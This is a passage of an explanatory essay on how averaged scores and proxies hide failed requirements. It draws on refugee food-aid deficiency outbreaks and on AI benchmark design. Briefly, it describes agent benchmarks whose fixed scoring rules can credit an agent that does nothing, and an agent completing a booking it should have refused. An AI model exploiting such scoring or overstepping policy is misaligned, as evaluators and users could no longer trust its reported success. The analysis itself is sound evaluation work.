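# How aggregate scores and proxy metrics hide a failed requirement, and how to test for it

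## What a binding requirement is and how a score can miss it

People who evaluate complex systems, such as schools, countries, medicines, cars and AI models, usually average many measurements into an aggregate score or measure a proxy, which is something easier to observe than the quality they care about. These summaries save time and make comparison possible, but a system can score well and still fail at the one thing its users depend on.

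Suppose a system must meet six equally weighted requirements, each with a minimum score of 70 out of 100. The evaluator passes any system that averages 80 or more.

| Requirement | Score | Minimum | Score ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 1.36 |
| B | 92 | 70 | 1.31 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 1.29 |
| D | 94 | 70 | 1.34 |
| E | 91 | 70 | 1.30 |
| F | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 82 | | 1.17 |

The mean is 82, so the system passes overall, but it misses the minimum on F by 40 points. Another system that scored 82 on every requirement would have the same mean and fail none of them. Somebody who sees only the mean cannot tell the two apart. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that, because detail can be lost this way, whoever reports a result has to keep as much of it as the later decision will need.

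### Terms and notation

A *requirement* is a condition, with a stated minimum level, that the system must meet to serve its purpose. The *binding requirement* is the one that currently limits the outcome, and improving the others does not make up for it. In the example, the binding requirement is F. Raising A to E to 100 would lift the mean to 88, but the system would be as unfit as before.

A *proxy* is a quantity that evaluators measure instead of the requirement because it is cheaper or quicker. An *aggregate score* is a single number, usually an average, computed from many measurements. Most aggregates allow *compensation*, where a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another. A *gate* prevents compensation on a chosen dimension by setting a minimum that the system must meet regardless of its other scores.

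The notation is short. For each requirement j, the adequacy a_j is the achieved level divided by the required level:

a_j = achieved level / required level

The last column of the table lists these ratios. Where the requirement is a ceiling, such as a maximum error rate, the ratio turns over and becomes the permitted level divided by the observed one. The system is adequate only if every a_j is at least 1, which is the same as requiring that the smallest of them be at least 1. The usual score is instead a weighted sum,

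S = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_n·a_n

where the weights w_j add up to 1. These two calculations answer different questions. In the example the weighted sum is 1.17, comfortably above 1, while the smallest adequacy is 0.43.

### How much failure a weighted sum allows

If n dimensions are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, a system that scores 0 on one dimension and 1 on all the others averages 1 − 1/n. That is 0.83 with six dimensions, 0.90 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. Adding dimensions makes an evaluation look more thorough, but it also reduces how much a total failure on one dimension lowers the score. If scores can exceed 1 to reward surplus, as uncapped adequacy ratios do, the average can reach 1 despite the failure. For example, five requirements at 1.2 and one at 0 average exactly 1.

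A stricter pass mark can stop the mean from hiding a failed requirement, but it also rejects systems that meet every requirement. In the six-requirement example, the pass mark would have to be at least 95 to guarantee, from the mean alone, that no score was below 70. A system that scored 90 on every requirement would then fail.

Aggregate scores can also misrank systems. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that for any weighted average of at least two dimensions, there are two systems such that the one with the higher average is worse on the critical dimension. In the proof, system A gets full marks on everything except the critical dimension, where it gets zero, so it scores 1 minus that dimension's weight. System B gets the same mark on every dimension, slightly below A's total. With six equal weights, A scores 0.83 and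 ranks above B, which scores 0.80 throughout. Lonkar offers no data, and the proof needs none, but it doesn't show how often real evaluations go wrong in this way. Lonkar concludes that evaluators may use a composite score to rank systems that have all met the critical limits, but should not use it to decide whether they have met them.

Giving the critical dimension more weight helps less than it seems to, as Munda and Nardo explain in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (2005). In a weighted sum, the ratio of two variables' weights determines how much of one makes up for losing a unit of the other. The weights therefore set an exchange rate, although the builders of the indices that international bodies use to rank countries commonly treat them as statements of importance. This rate stays the same however little of the scarce good remains. In a sustainability index built this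 way, they note, clean air can compensate for a loss of potable water.

In the example, doubling the weight on F lowers the mean from 82 to 74.6, so the system now fails. But if the developer then raises the scores on A through E to 100, the weighted mean rises to exactly 80 and the system passes, even though F is still at 30.

One published AI score has this structure. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by averaging a model's results in ten cognitive domains. They describe AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58%. Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that this figure includes a zero for storing long-term memories. Raising that zero to 30 would add three points to the average, the same as a 30-point gain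 in any other domain. Fourati argues that a system with no long-term memory cannot count as general whatever its average, and prefers forms of averaging that penalise low values more heavily. The argument depends on memory being a requirement of generality, which is plausible for a claim about human-like breadth. Someone has to state the purpose before anyone can say which domains are requirements, because the same zero might not matter at all for a model that translates single documents.

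Gates build such a statement into the scoring rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks records of actions by AI agents (models that use software to carry out tasks). AgentPex takes an average of its checks, weighted 3, 2 or 1, then caps the result at the lowest score on any critical check. The check that compares the final state with the predicted one normally has low priority, but it becomes critical when the outcome is wrong, for example when an agent completes a booking it should have refused. Under such a cap, the system in the table would score 30 if F were marked as critical.

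### The law of the minimum

The idea that one shortage can set the result for a whole system comes from farming. In the 1820s the German agronomist and chemist Carl Sprengel analysed soils and plants to find out what crops feed on. Salt, spread as a fertiliser, helped some fields and did nothing for others. In a passage from an 1828 article, translated in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999), Sprengel argued that the unresponsive soils either held enough salt already or lacked some other necessary substance. He wrote that a plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if any one of them is missing, and will always grow poorly if any one is too scarce.

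In 1855, the chemist Justus von Liebig published a three-part version of the rule now usually called Liebig's law of the minimum. Under this law, the input that is scarcest relative to need limits the harvest. One part of his version is that adding more of a nutrient to soil already rich in it does not raise the yield. *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* similarly describes the limiting nutrient as the one least available relative to the organism's overall requirement. A field can hold far more nitrogen than zinc and still run short of nitrogen first, because crops use so much more of it. The ratio of supply to need is the adequacy a_j, and under Liebig's law the smallest a_j determines growth.

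Liebig's law of the minimum is only approximate in biology. In *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, Tang and Riley (2021) started from the law of mass action, which describes how reaction rates depend on the amounts of the reacting substances, and derived three simplified models of growth on two nutrients. The minimum rule was the crudest of the three. They then fitted all three to eight sets of measurements. The minimum rule did about as well as the other models on two sets from algae grown with varying supplies of phosphorus and vitamin B12. It fitted badly on six sets from plants given different combinations of nitrogen and phosphorus, which Tang and Riley took as a sign that both nutrients were limiting the plants at once. The trace-metals review describes a form of this co-limitation in which adding either nutrient alone has no effect but adding both together does.

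The limiting factor can also change. In experiments reported in *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, bacteria grew where several nutrients were scarce, and magnesium initially limited their growth. As the populations adapted to low magnesium, nitrogen began to affect their growth.

These findings weaken one half of the analogy with evaluation, the idea that exactly one requirement binds and all other improvements are wasted. Two requirements can hold a system back together, and a developer who repairs F may find that something else now limits the outcome. The other half, that every a_j must reach 1, does not depend on Liebig's law being exact, because it follows from what a requirement is.

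### Two routes to a hidden failure

A failed requirement can go unnoticed because nobody measured it, because it was measured only through a poor proxy, or because it was measured well but then averaged with other results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into three operations: selecting the test items, scoring the model on each item, and aggregating the item scores. The usual accuracy figure uses every item, scores each as 0 or 1, and takes the unweighted mean. The first two problems arise in selection or scoring, and the third arises in aggregation.

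Legal research software is an example of a failure that went unmeasured. According to Reynolds, vendors of tools that draw on retrieved legal documents advertised them as free of "hallucination", the confident production of false material. The vendors based this claim on how they had built the tools instead of measuring the output. When independent researchers ran a preregistered evaluation, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

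A proxy can also fail in a test that looks careful. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines widely used benchmarks for AI agents, several of which score each task by one fixed rule. τ-bench compares the state of a database with the expected state, OSWorld runs a custom script, and SWE-bench, which tests programming, runs unit tests on the code. Such a rule always gives the same result for the same output. Evaluators often check the quality of scoring by seeing whether two raters agree, but here there is no second rater. If the rule is a bad proxy for success, it is what the paper calls "reliable and wrong simultaneously". For example, if an agent should refuse a customer's request, the database should end unchanged, so comparing database states alone cannot distinguish an agent that understood the policy and refused from one that did nothing.

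A score can also count a failure but give it too little weight. Developers of text-recognition software often report the share of characters that the software gets wrong. If the software drops the minus sign from a payment, that counts as one wrong character. On a page of 2,000 characters with no other errors, the software is still 99.95% accurate, although, as Lonkar observes, a lost minus sign is not equivalent to a wrong letter in a paragraph of narrative. The same happens in benchmarks made of many questions. Under a plain mean, a requirement's weight is its share of the questions, whether or not anyone chose that weight. If 20 questions out of 1,000 test the critical requirement, a model that fails all 20 loses two percentage points.

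These two problems need different remedies. When the evaluator has never measured the requirement, reweighting the existing scores can't recover it, and somebody has to design a new test or find a better proxy. When the average has absorbed the failure, the evaluator already has the evidence, and reporting the dimensions separately with a gate on the critical one will expose the failure with almost no extra work. Confusing the two problems wastes effort and can make matters worse. For example, an evaluator might discover a missing dimension, build a good test for it, and then average the result equally with six existing scores. The average can then hide the failure, because a system that scores zero on the new test and perfectly on the other six still scores 0.86 overall.

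### Goodhart's law, and failures that nobody engineered

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. A proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but once money, reputation or the training of a model depends on the proxy, people look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways don't advance the goal. For example, a school under pressure to raise its test scores can drill pupils on the test without improving their understanding of the subject.

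Goodhart's law covers only some hidden failures. Nobody tuned the six scores in the table to reach 82; averaging them was enough to hide the failure. A fixed scoring rule can give credit to an agent that does nothing, even if its developers didn't know about the benchmark. Keeping test questions secret or changing them regularly, the usual protections against gaming, doesn't help in these cases, because the evaluator chose the wrong thing to measure or combined the results badly. Relief agencies that planned refugees' rations by calories had no motive to inflate the calorie count, but deficiency diseases still broke out.

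## Food aid judged by calories, and the deficiency diseases that followed

Humanitarian agencies commonly plan food aid around a population average of 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day. Planners seldom have accurate information about who lives in a camp, so they assume a standard mix of people, a level of physical activity and an air temperature (Seal 2026, *Development of NutVal version 5*).

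People who get too little energy from food lose weight and eventually starve. Planners also use energy as a proxy for an adequate diet, because they can add up the kilocalories in a shipment of maize, beans and oil before it leaves port. But the total doesn't show whether the food contains enough vitamins and minerals, and extra energy doesn't make up for a shortage of them. Too little vitamin C causes scurvy, with bleeding gums and swollen joints. Too little thiamin (vitamin B1) causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and the heart. Too little niacin (vitamin B3) causes pellagra, which typically produces a rash on sun-exposed skin and can lead to dementia and death.

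The cheapest calories tend to come from foods that lack vitamins. Briend points out in *Towards the Overdue Elimination of Deficiency Disease Epidemics* that refugees around the world receive much the same cereal, beans and oil, which are the cheapest sources of energy, protein and fat on the world market. When the cereal is maize, this diet has no vitamin A, C or B12 and very little niacin. Berry-Koch, Moench and colleagues report in *Alleviation of nutritional deficiency diseases in refugees* that the usual ration in African camps in the 1980s followed the recommendations for emergency food aid but contained almost no vitamin A, vitamin C, iron or folic acid. In 1989 nearly eight million refugees depended almost entirely on distributed food. Scurvy and pellagra take two or three months to appear on a deficient diet, so a new camp could complete several distributions before anyone fell ill.

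### Enough calories, too few vitamins: Nepal, 1993–94

The clearest example of adequate calories without adequate vitamins comes from the camps in Nepal that housed about 85,000 refugees from Bhutan. Agencies gave them polished rice, lentils, oil, salt, sugar and fresh vegetables. *Pellagra and its prevention and control in major emergencies* (Weise Prinzo, 2000), a review for the World Health Organization (WHO), reports that these rations supplied enough calories. Wasting (being dangerously thin for one's height) quickly fell to 5%. The camps also had well-managed water, health and sanitation services.

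In September 1993, however, cases of beriberi appeared. The agencies set up surveillance for vitamin and mineral deficiencies only after this, and health workers soon reported pellagra and scurvy as well. The low rate of wasting did not reveal the deficiencies, because people can maintain their weight while becoming deficient in thiamin.

Investigators identified several likely causes. Polishing rice strips away the outer layers, which hold much of its thiamin. Vegetables had spoiled and lost much of their vitamin content before people received them. Refugees who tried to trade part of their ration for other food got poor exchange rates. Weise Prinzo does not estimate how much each cause contributed, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the case. A planner who checked the vitamins in the intended food basket might have counted vegetables that later spoiled.

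The agencies then added 40 g a day of blended food, a flour of cereals and legumes fortified with vitamins and minerals. New cases of pellagra had peaked in March 1994 at 0.57 per 10,000 people per day, or about five a day across the camps, and fell to zero by January 1995. No camp went without the blend for comparison, so other changes may have helped.

Later evidence suggests that the blend mattered. *Suspected Outbreak of Riboflavin Deficiency among Populations Reliant on Food Assistance* (Nichols, Talley and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of Bhutanese refugees carried out after agencies withdrew a fortified cereal blend in 1999. Of 463 randomly chosen adolescents, 26.8% had angular stomatitis (sores at the corners of the mouth), which most often results from a lack of riboflavin (vitamin B2). Withdrawing the blend may not account for all of these cases, because the improved ration of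 1994 was already short of riboflavin, calcium and vitamin A.

### Niacin that the body could not absorb: Malawi, 1989–90

From 1987, about 900,000 Mozambicans fled war into Malawi, where relief agencies fed them mainly on maize. A pellagra epidemic followed, which shows that a vitamin count, like a calorie count, can be a poor proxy.

People absorb niacin from food and also make it from tryptophan, an amino acid found in protein. Nutritionists count 60 mg of tryptophan as 1 mg of niacin and add the two to get *niacin equivalents*. Maize complicates the sum because most of its niacin is chemically bound, and people can absorb only about 30% of it. Cooks in Central America have traditionally soaked maize in lime-water, which frees the niacin, but the practice did not spread with the crop.

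Weise Prinzo's tables for Malawi give both the total and the absorbable amount of niacin. The daily ration included 400 g of maize flour, which contains 5.6 mg of niacin and enough tryptophan to make another 1.3 mg, for a total of 6.9 mg. The absorbable amount is the 1.3 mg from tryptophan plus 30% of the 5.6 mg, or about 3.0 mg. The table below repeats this calculation for the ration that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, recommended and for the one that refugees received in 1990. The last row divides each total by the daily requirement of 12 mg.

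| Food | Recommended (g) | Total niacin equivalents (mg) | Absorbable (mg) | Distributed in 1990 (g) | Total niacin equivalents (mg) | Absorbable (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize flour | 400 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 400 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Dried beans | 60 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Groundnuts | 60 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11.4 | 7.5 | | 7.9 | 4.0 |
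| Total ÷ 12 mg | | 0.95 | 0.63 | | 0.66 | 0.33 |

A planner who looked only at total niacin would have judged the recommended ration almost adequate, at 95% of the requirement, but its absorbable niacin met only 63%. The ration was therefore already too low when the supply of groundnuts (peanuts) failed from January to May 1989 and again from January to July 1990. Without groundnuts, refugees received a third of the niacin they needed. Their actual intake may have been even lower, because Berry-Koch and colleagues report that relief beans were often so poor that they took up to eight hours to cook, and many refugees did not have the fuel.

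According to the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), health workers found 1,169 cases of pellagra at 11 refugee sites between July and October 1989. CDC's *Outbreak of Pellagra Among Mozambican Refugees* reports 17,878 cases among 285,942 refugees, or 6.3%, from February to October 1990, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 13.2% between sites. Malfait, Moren and colleagues (1993), in *An outbreak of pellagra related to changes in dietary niacin*, later put the number of cases at 18,276. Before the 1989 outbreak, the national surveillance system recorded pellagra under unspecified "nutritional disorders", so nobody could have followed the disease from the official totals. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières then began to record it separately.

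To find out what protected people, the charity compared 126 patients with 126 other refugees of the same age, sex and location. Those who ate groundnuts every day had about a tenth of the odds of pellagra. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.01 to 0.95), but it agrees with the timing of the outbreaks. People who had a garden or milled their maize at home had about a third of the odds. Home milling probably adds little niacin, and CDC suggested it was a sign of access to other food.

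Agencies brought groundnuts back in August 1990, but pellagra persisted, as the table suggests it would, since even the full recommended ration contained too little absorbable niacin. They then added niacin to bean meal and, in 1991, to about 70% of the maize flour, which provided roughly 40 to 45 mg per person per day after cooking losses.

Women developed pellagra 7.8 times as often as men, although the ration per person was the same, so the niacin figures do not explain who fell ill. CDC proposed that women had higher needs and ate less meat, fish and nuts. Weise Prinzo also mentions the argument that women worked outdoors more, and that sun exposure would have brought out the rash.

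It is also unclear whether this ration met its calorie target. By ordinary food values, the foods listed for 1990 provide only about 1,600 kcal. But CDC put the absorbable niacin at less than 2.0 mg per 1,000 kcal, which implies that a ration containing 4.0 mg had more than 2,000 kcal. The list may leave out foods such as oil, which contain energy but no niacin. Malawi is therefore good evidence about how to count niacin, but weaker evidence than Nepal that a satisfactory calorie total hid a vitamin shortage.

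### An average that did not fit the people: Kakuma, 2017–18

In August 2017, young South Sudanese men in Kakuma, a camp of 148,000 people in Kenya, began visiting a clinic with calf pain, chest pain and swollen gums. Clinic staff could not diagnose the illness and gave some of them antibiotics and painkillers, which did not help. In March 2018, investigators from CDC and UNHCR identified 45 suspected cases of scurvy, all in males aged 12 to 32. Between seven and ten patients had been unable to walk.

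*Scurvy Outbreak Among South Sudanese Adolescents and Young Men* (Ververs, Muriithi and colleagues, 2019) traces the outbreak partly to the 2,100 kcal average. Moderately active boys of 14 to 18 need 3,000 to 3,400 kcal a day, and active young men can need up to 3,900. In a household with small children, the children's lower needs offset the higher needs of others. But nine of the 14 households for which the investigators recorded members' ages consisted entirely of males between 13 and 22.

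The ration did not even reach the average. After 2015 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) replaced part of the cereal with electronic cash so that people could choose a more varied diet. Shortages of food and money reduced the rest, and in 2017 and 2018 the food provided only 900 to 1,700 kcal. All 45 patients sensibly bought more calories, spending the whole allowance on staples such as sorghum and split peas, and sometimes salt. Forty-three had not bought any fruit, vegetables or potatoes since they arrived. Even with these purchases, they could have reached only 1,800 to 2,900 kcal, depending on household size.

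The diet at Kakuma was short of both calories and vitamin C, so this is not a case of adequate calories hiding a vitamin shortage. The two shortages were connected because refugees had to meet their energy needs first, which used up the cash that planners had counted on for vitamin C.

The ration included 40 g a day of corn and soy flour fortified with vitamin C. The raw flour contained 90 mg of the vitamin per 100 g, so each person received 36 mg a day. In April 2018 WFP simulated the cooking in a laboratory and found that less than 16% of the vitamin survived, leaving under 6 mg. Briend estimates that preventing scurvy takes about 10 mg a day and gives 30 mg per 100 g as a typical figure for cooked blended flour. At that concentration, 40 g would supply 12 mg, which is just enough, but the amount WFP found would be too little.

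The diagnosis is less certain than the dietary calculations. Blood from three patients contained 2.71, 2.89 and 3.06 mg of vitamin C per litre, which is low but within the normal range of 2 to 14. Deficiency is defined as a level below 2. The investigators based the diagnosis on symptoms, diet and response to treatment. Every patient who took vitamin C reported improvement within a week, and those who had been unable to walk recovered. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the patients reported their own symptoms, and the investigators arrived after the outbreak had begun to subside.

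### Rations that had to last too long: Karamoja, 2009–10

A ration can also look adequate because planners divide it by the wrong number of days. In 2009, after three years of drought and failed crops, many people in the Karamoja region of Uganda depended on food aid. WFP estimated that they could find 30% of their food themselves, so it planned to provide the other 70% of 2,100 kcal a day, or 1,470 kcal, and to distribute the food every 30 days.

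Nichols and colleagues recalculated the ration from distribution records for April to December 2009. They divided the food handed out at each of 18 locations by the number of days until the next distribution.

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions per location | 9 | 5 (4 at one location) |
| Average interval | 30 days | 56.9 days |
| Energy per person per day | 1,470 kcal | 1,032 kcal |
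| Share of 2,100 kcal | 70% | 49% |

Intervals between distributions ranged from 17 to 122 days. The planned ration had supplied 66% of the recommended riboflavin, but 55% of the actual distributions supplied less than half. These figures do not allow for losses in storage and cooking, so people probably consumed even less.

The investigation began in August 2009, when health workers on a vaccination campaign noticed sores on the mouths and gums of children in one village. The sores suggested riboflavin deficiency, but the evidence did not confirm an outbreak. A house-to-house screening of 179,172 people found such sores in only 399, or 0.2%. Workers had already handed out vitamin tablets where they had seen the first cases, which may have lowered the count. The ration records came from a neighbouring district, though one with the same planned ration and similar delays. Nobody had measured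 vitamin levels in the population beforehand, so the investigators could not tell whether they had changed.

Blood tests showed riboflavin deficiency in 84.5% of 58 people with sores and in 94.4% of 18 people without them, so a health worker who looked only for sores could miss people who were deficient. The people tested were a convenience sample from three clinics, so these percentages do not describe the district.

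### Why many deficient rations cause no visible disease

The nutrients in a ration are not the same as the nutrients that people absorb. For a single nutrient, the relation is roughly:

absorbed per day = (amount issued ÷ days it must last) × share eaten × share that survives cooking × share absorbed + amount absorbed from other food

In Karamoja the planners had the wrong number of days. In Kakuma they overestimated the share of vitamin C that survived cooking, and in Malawi counting total niacin overstated the share that people absorbed. In Nepal the spoiled vegetables left people with less to eat.

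The last term works in the other direction. Weise Prinzo observes that in many emergencies the general ration lacks enough vitamins and minerals, yet people do not develop visible signs of deficiency because they obtain other food. In Malawi, for example, less than 0.5% of refugees developed pellagra in villages where they lived among the local population, compared with 1.2% to 11.3% in districts where they lived in camps. In Kuito, a besieged town in Angola, agencies supplied 7.5 to 9.5 mg of niacin a day in 1999, again below the requirement of 12 mg. By the end of November, 2.6 in every 1,000 inhabitants had developed pellagra, a small fraction of the Malawi rate. Many residents did not receive the general ration, so the comparison is rough, but a calculated shortfall does not determine how many people fall ill.

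Briend takes a harder line, calling deficiency epidemics "all highly predictable" and arguing that agencies should act as soon as a ration is low in any key nutrient. Weise Prinzo agrees that the pellagra outbreaks of the 1990s were predictable in theory from the rations, at least in hindsight. The two positions are compatible because deficient rations preceded the known outbreaks, but many other deficient rations led to no recorded outbreak. An agency that responded to every deficient ration would often be protecting people who had found enough food elsewhere.

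Low cost is the best argument for responding anyway. Briend calculates that enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy costs about 0.0001 euros per person per day when bought in bulk. Even if transport and processing raised this a hundredfold, it would be one cent. Adding the nutrient may be cheaper than finding out what else people eat, especially in a war. Briend also wants agencies to work more closely with the food industry, but until shortly before he wrote, he had been a consultant to Nutriset, which makes food products for emergencies.

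The absence of visible disease is also weak evidence that a diet is adequate. In Kuito, health workers diagnosed pellagra from the skin rash. Weise Prinzo notes that young children eating the same diet would have been just as short of niacin but would seldom have shown the classic signs, so the case count greatly underestimated the deficiency.

### A randomised comparison of two food boxes

None of these investigations could compare groups that had been randomly assigned different rations. A trial in Egypt did, although its participants were poor households that lived at home and could also buy food. Researchers assigned 150 communities to receive a monthly box of staples, a more varied "nutrition-sensitive" box, or no box. They selected 16 eligible households in each community and surveyed them before the programme and again in March 2023, after at least three distributions.

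The staple box held nine items and the varied box 17. The varied box had about 25% more calories and cost twice as much. *Targeting of Food Aid Programs* (Mahmoud and Kurdi, 2025) reports the effects on three indicators. The first is energy intake, calculated from what each household's female head remembered eating and drinking over 24 hours. The second is the Food Insecurity Experience Scale, which counts "yes" answers to eight questions, from worrying about food to going a whole day without eating. The third is the Household Dietary Diversity Score, which counts how many of 12 food groups the household ate from in the past week.

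| Indicator | Average without a box | Effect of staple box | Effect of varied box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, as a share of the recommended amount | 78% | +3 points (not statistically significant) | +6 points |
| Food insecurity experience (0–8, lower is better) | 6 | about −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Dietary diversity (0–12) | 9 | about +0.3 | +0.9 |

The varied box did significantly better on food insecurity and dietary diversity, but the difference in energy intake was less clear. Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2024) called the effect of the staple box negligible in an earlier analysis of the trial, *Evidence from a Randomized Intervention in Egypt*. They estimated that the varied box raised energy intake by 12%, protein by 13% and iron by 19%.

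The choice of indicator would affect which box an agency bought. The two boxes had effects of similar size on the questions about skipping meals and going without food, so an agency that cared only about severe hunger could reasonably choose the cheaper one, while an agency that looked at dietary diversity would see a clear advantage for the other. Mahmoud and Kurdi also found that the households likely to gain most on one indicator were not always the same as those for another. They saw choosing between nutritional goals as a bigger problem than choosing between the neediest households and those that would benefit most.

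The trial can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra food and money, because the better box had more of everything. A statistical test could not rule out that the better box simply delivered twice the benefit for twice the cost. The researchers relied on what people said they ate, so the results do not show whether anyone's vitamin or iron levels changed.

### Proxy indicators of food insecurity

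Relief agencies in a war or mass displacement can seldom measure what households eat, so they use short questionnaires, including the two in the Egyptian trial. Using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), analysts combine the answers with other evidence to place each area in one of five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine. They assign an area to one of the three most severe phases when more than 20% of its people face that level of severity.

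In *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance*, published by the Food Security Portal, Brendan Rice and Rob Vos of the International Food Policy Research Institute describe a test of whether these questionnaires can substitute for one another or for calories. They compared five of the questionnaires across thousands of areas and several survey rounds. Correlations were generally very low, even between indicators of similar things. For example, two measures of dietary diversity were only moderately correlated.

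No indicator correlated strongly with the estimated shortfall in calories either, and Rice and Vos conclude that agencies cannot reliably use measures of diversity or hunger as proxies for it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had measured the shortfall. Rice and Vos assumed the same shortfall for everyone in a given phase. A questionnaire that tracked real differences between households could still correlate poorly with such a rough estimate. A proper test of the proxies would need surveys that record both households' answers and the food they ate.

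The area phases also hide differences between households. In areas in the mildest phase, 46% of people fell below the minimum for dietary diversity, while 35% of people in areas classified as an emergency met it. The choice of indicator changes how much aid a country appears to need. Rice and Vos estimated the annual cost of closing the food gap in Afghanistan at $311 million using a hunger score and $653 million using dietary diversity. For Bangladesh, the estimates ran from zero to $1.4 billion. Rice and Vos present these figures as illustrations and advise against using them to plan operations.

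Better calorie estimates would help agencies decide how much food to send, but they would not reveal a niacin shortage. None of the questionnaires would either, although people who eat more varied food probably get more vitamins.

### Checking each nutrient separately

Planners can check a ration for vitamins before distributing it, and free software such as NutVal, an Excel spreadsheet, has made this easy for years. UNHCR developed the first version in the late 1990s, and it covered energy, protein, fat and seven vitamins and minerals in 112 foods. Version 5, which Seal released in December 2024 and described in a July 2026 paper, covers energy and 21 nutrients in 270 foods. The nutrients include every vitamin and mineral that researchers have linked to a deficiency outbreak in an emergency.

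The user enters the daily amount of each food into NutVal, which adds up the energy and each nutrient. It compares each total separately with the requirement of the chosen population group, so a surplus of one nutrient cannot offset a shortage of another. The 14 groups include the general population, several age groups, pregnant and breastfeeding women, and people in detention. A planner in Kakuma could have seen from such a comparison that an average ration would not suit a household of young men.

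NutVal also has upper limits, because agencies now distribute several highly fortified foods together and some people may get too much of a nutrient. The upper limit for energy is 115% of the requirement. The limits for vitamins and minerals are published safety limits, where these exist. Scientists have not set limits for some nutrients, such as thiamin and riboflavin, because reviews found no harm from high intakes.

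Users can add foods and allow for people who depend only partly on aid, but they cannot replace the nutrient requirements. Seal considered letting them, since some countries have their own dietary guidelines. He kept the requirements fixed so that agencies would work to the same standard and parties to a conflict could not manipulate it.

The software counts grams of protein but not protein quality, which depends on the balance of amino acids. Its food data are also incomplete. The database has thiamin, riboflavin and niacin values for 99% of foods but iodine values for only 15%, so a planner cannot rely on the iodine total as much as the niacin total.

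NutVal's calculations also rely on the assumptions that households share food in a way that meets everyone's needs, that cooking destroys few nutrients, and that selling or trading food does not reduce the nutrients available. Seal acknowledges that none of these may hold and recommends checking what people do with their food after each distribution. The Kakuma investigators used the previous version of NutVal to estimate diets, but only a separate cooking test showed that most of the vitamin C was gone. Even a perfect calculation may reveal a shortage that an agency cannot afford to fix. Calcium is particularly hard to supply without dairy products, and Seal plans a future version that will help users decide which shortages to address first.

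These checks have become more urgent as budgets shrink. Rice and Vos report that the number of people in a food crisis has nearly doubled in five years, to 300 million, while humanitarian funding has almost halved. Seal warns that recent cuts could bring back large outbreaks of deficiency disease, though the evidence so far is indirect. He cites an outbreak of nerve disease in Gaza as suggestive of severe vitamin B deficiency, but there are few data on vitamin levels there, and the siege, rather than funding cuts, could have caused any deficiency. Agencies now report far fewer major deficiency outbreaks than they once did. Seal says it is difficult to know how much of this decline reflects better rations and how much reflects less attention and data collection.

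## Finding which requirement binds

A planner can use NutVal to list every nutrient that a ration lacks, but an agency with little money also has to decide which shortage to fix first. Evaluators of other systems face the same decision, often without a list to start from. They can approach it in four steps:

1. State the outcome that the system exists to produce.
2. List every condition that the outcome depends on.
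3. Give each condition a minimum level.
4. Test which condition limits the outcome now.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs the patient now takes. The hospital needs the doctor to continue the right treatment, so the system has to find the relevant records, copy drug doses correctly, leave a gap where information is missing instead of inventing it, keep out other patients' details, and finish before the patient goes home.

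The minimum for each condition comes from working backwards from the outcome. If the hospital will accept one wrong dose in every 10,000 letters sent, and the pharmacists who check the drafts catch 90% of wrong doses, the software can make at most one wrong dose per 1,000 letters. The pharmacists' 90% catch rate then becomes a requirement too. Early minimums are often guesses, which is one reason to test which condition limits the outcome instead of picking the one with the lowest ratio of score to minimum.

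### Drawing up the list

Developers who list the requirements by themselves tend to include what they already measure. In hazard analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, analysts start from a harm and work out what would have to go wrong to cause it. For example, a patient could take ten times the right dose if the software misread a decimal point, used an old record or opened another patient's file, and nobody noticed. Each of these causes adds a requirement to the list. Analysts can do this before anyone gets hurt, but they will only find failures they can imagine.

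Incident records contain failures that nobody imagined, if people recorded them in a recognisable form. A hospital that files wrong doses under "documentation errors" could lose track of them, as happened with pellagra in Malawi. Evaluators should therefore read the incident descriptions, including those of near misses, as well as count the incidents in each category.

People affected by a failure often know about conditions that appear in neither source. Refugees in Malawi knew that the beans took hours to cook and that they lacked the fuel. Patients and family doctors deal with the mistakes in discharge letters, so they are better people to ask than the managers who bought the software. Those affected may still blame the wrong cause, so their accounts can add a condition to the list but can't establish that it binds.

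### Four tests from development economics

In *Growth Diagnostics*, the economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) criticised giving poor countries a long list of reforms, because governments have the political and administrative capacity for only a few at a time. They proposed looking for the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would do most for economic growth.

The most binding constraint may not be the worst-looking problem. A country might tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet abolishing the tax would hardly affect growth if firms saw nothing worth investing in. In the paper's mathematical model, each constraint has a multiplier, λ, which is the direct gain in welfare from loosening it slightly. When a constraint does not bind, its λ is zero. Loosening one constraint can also make others better or worse, so for constraint j:

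total gain = λ_j + side effects on the other constraints, each weighted by its own λ

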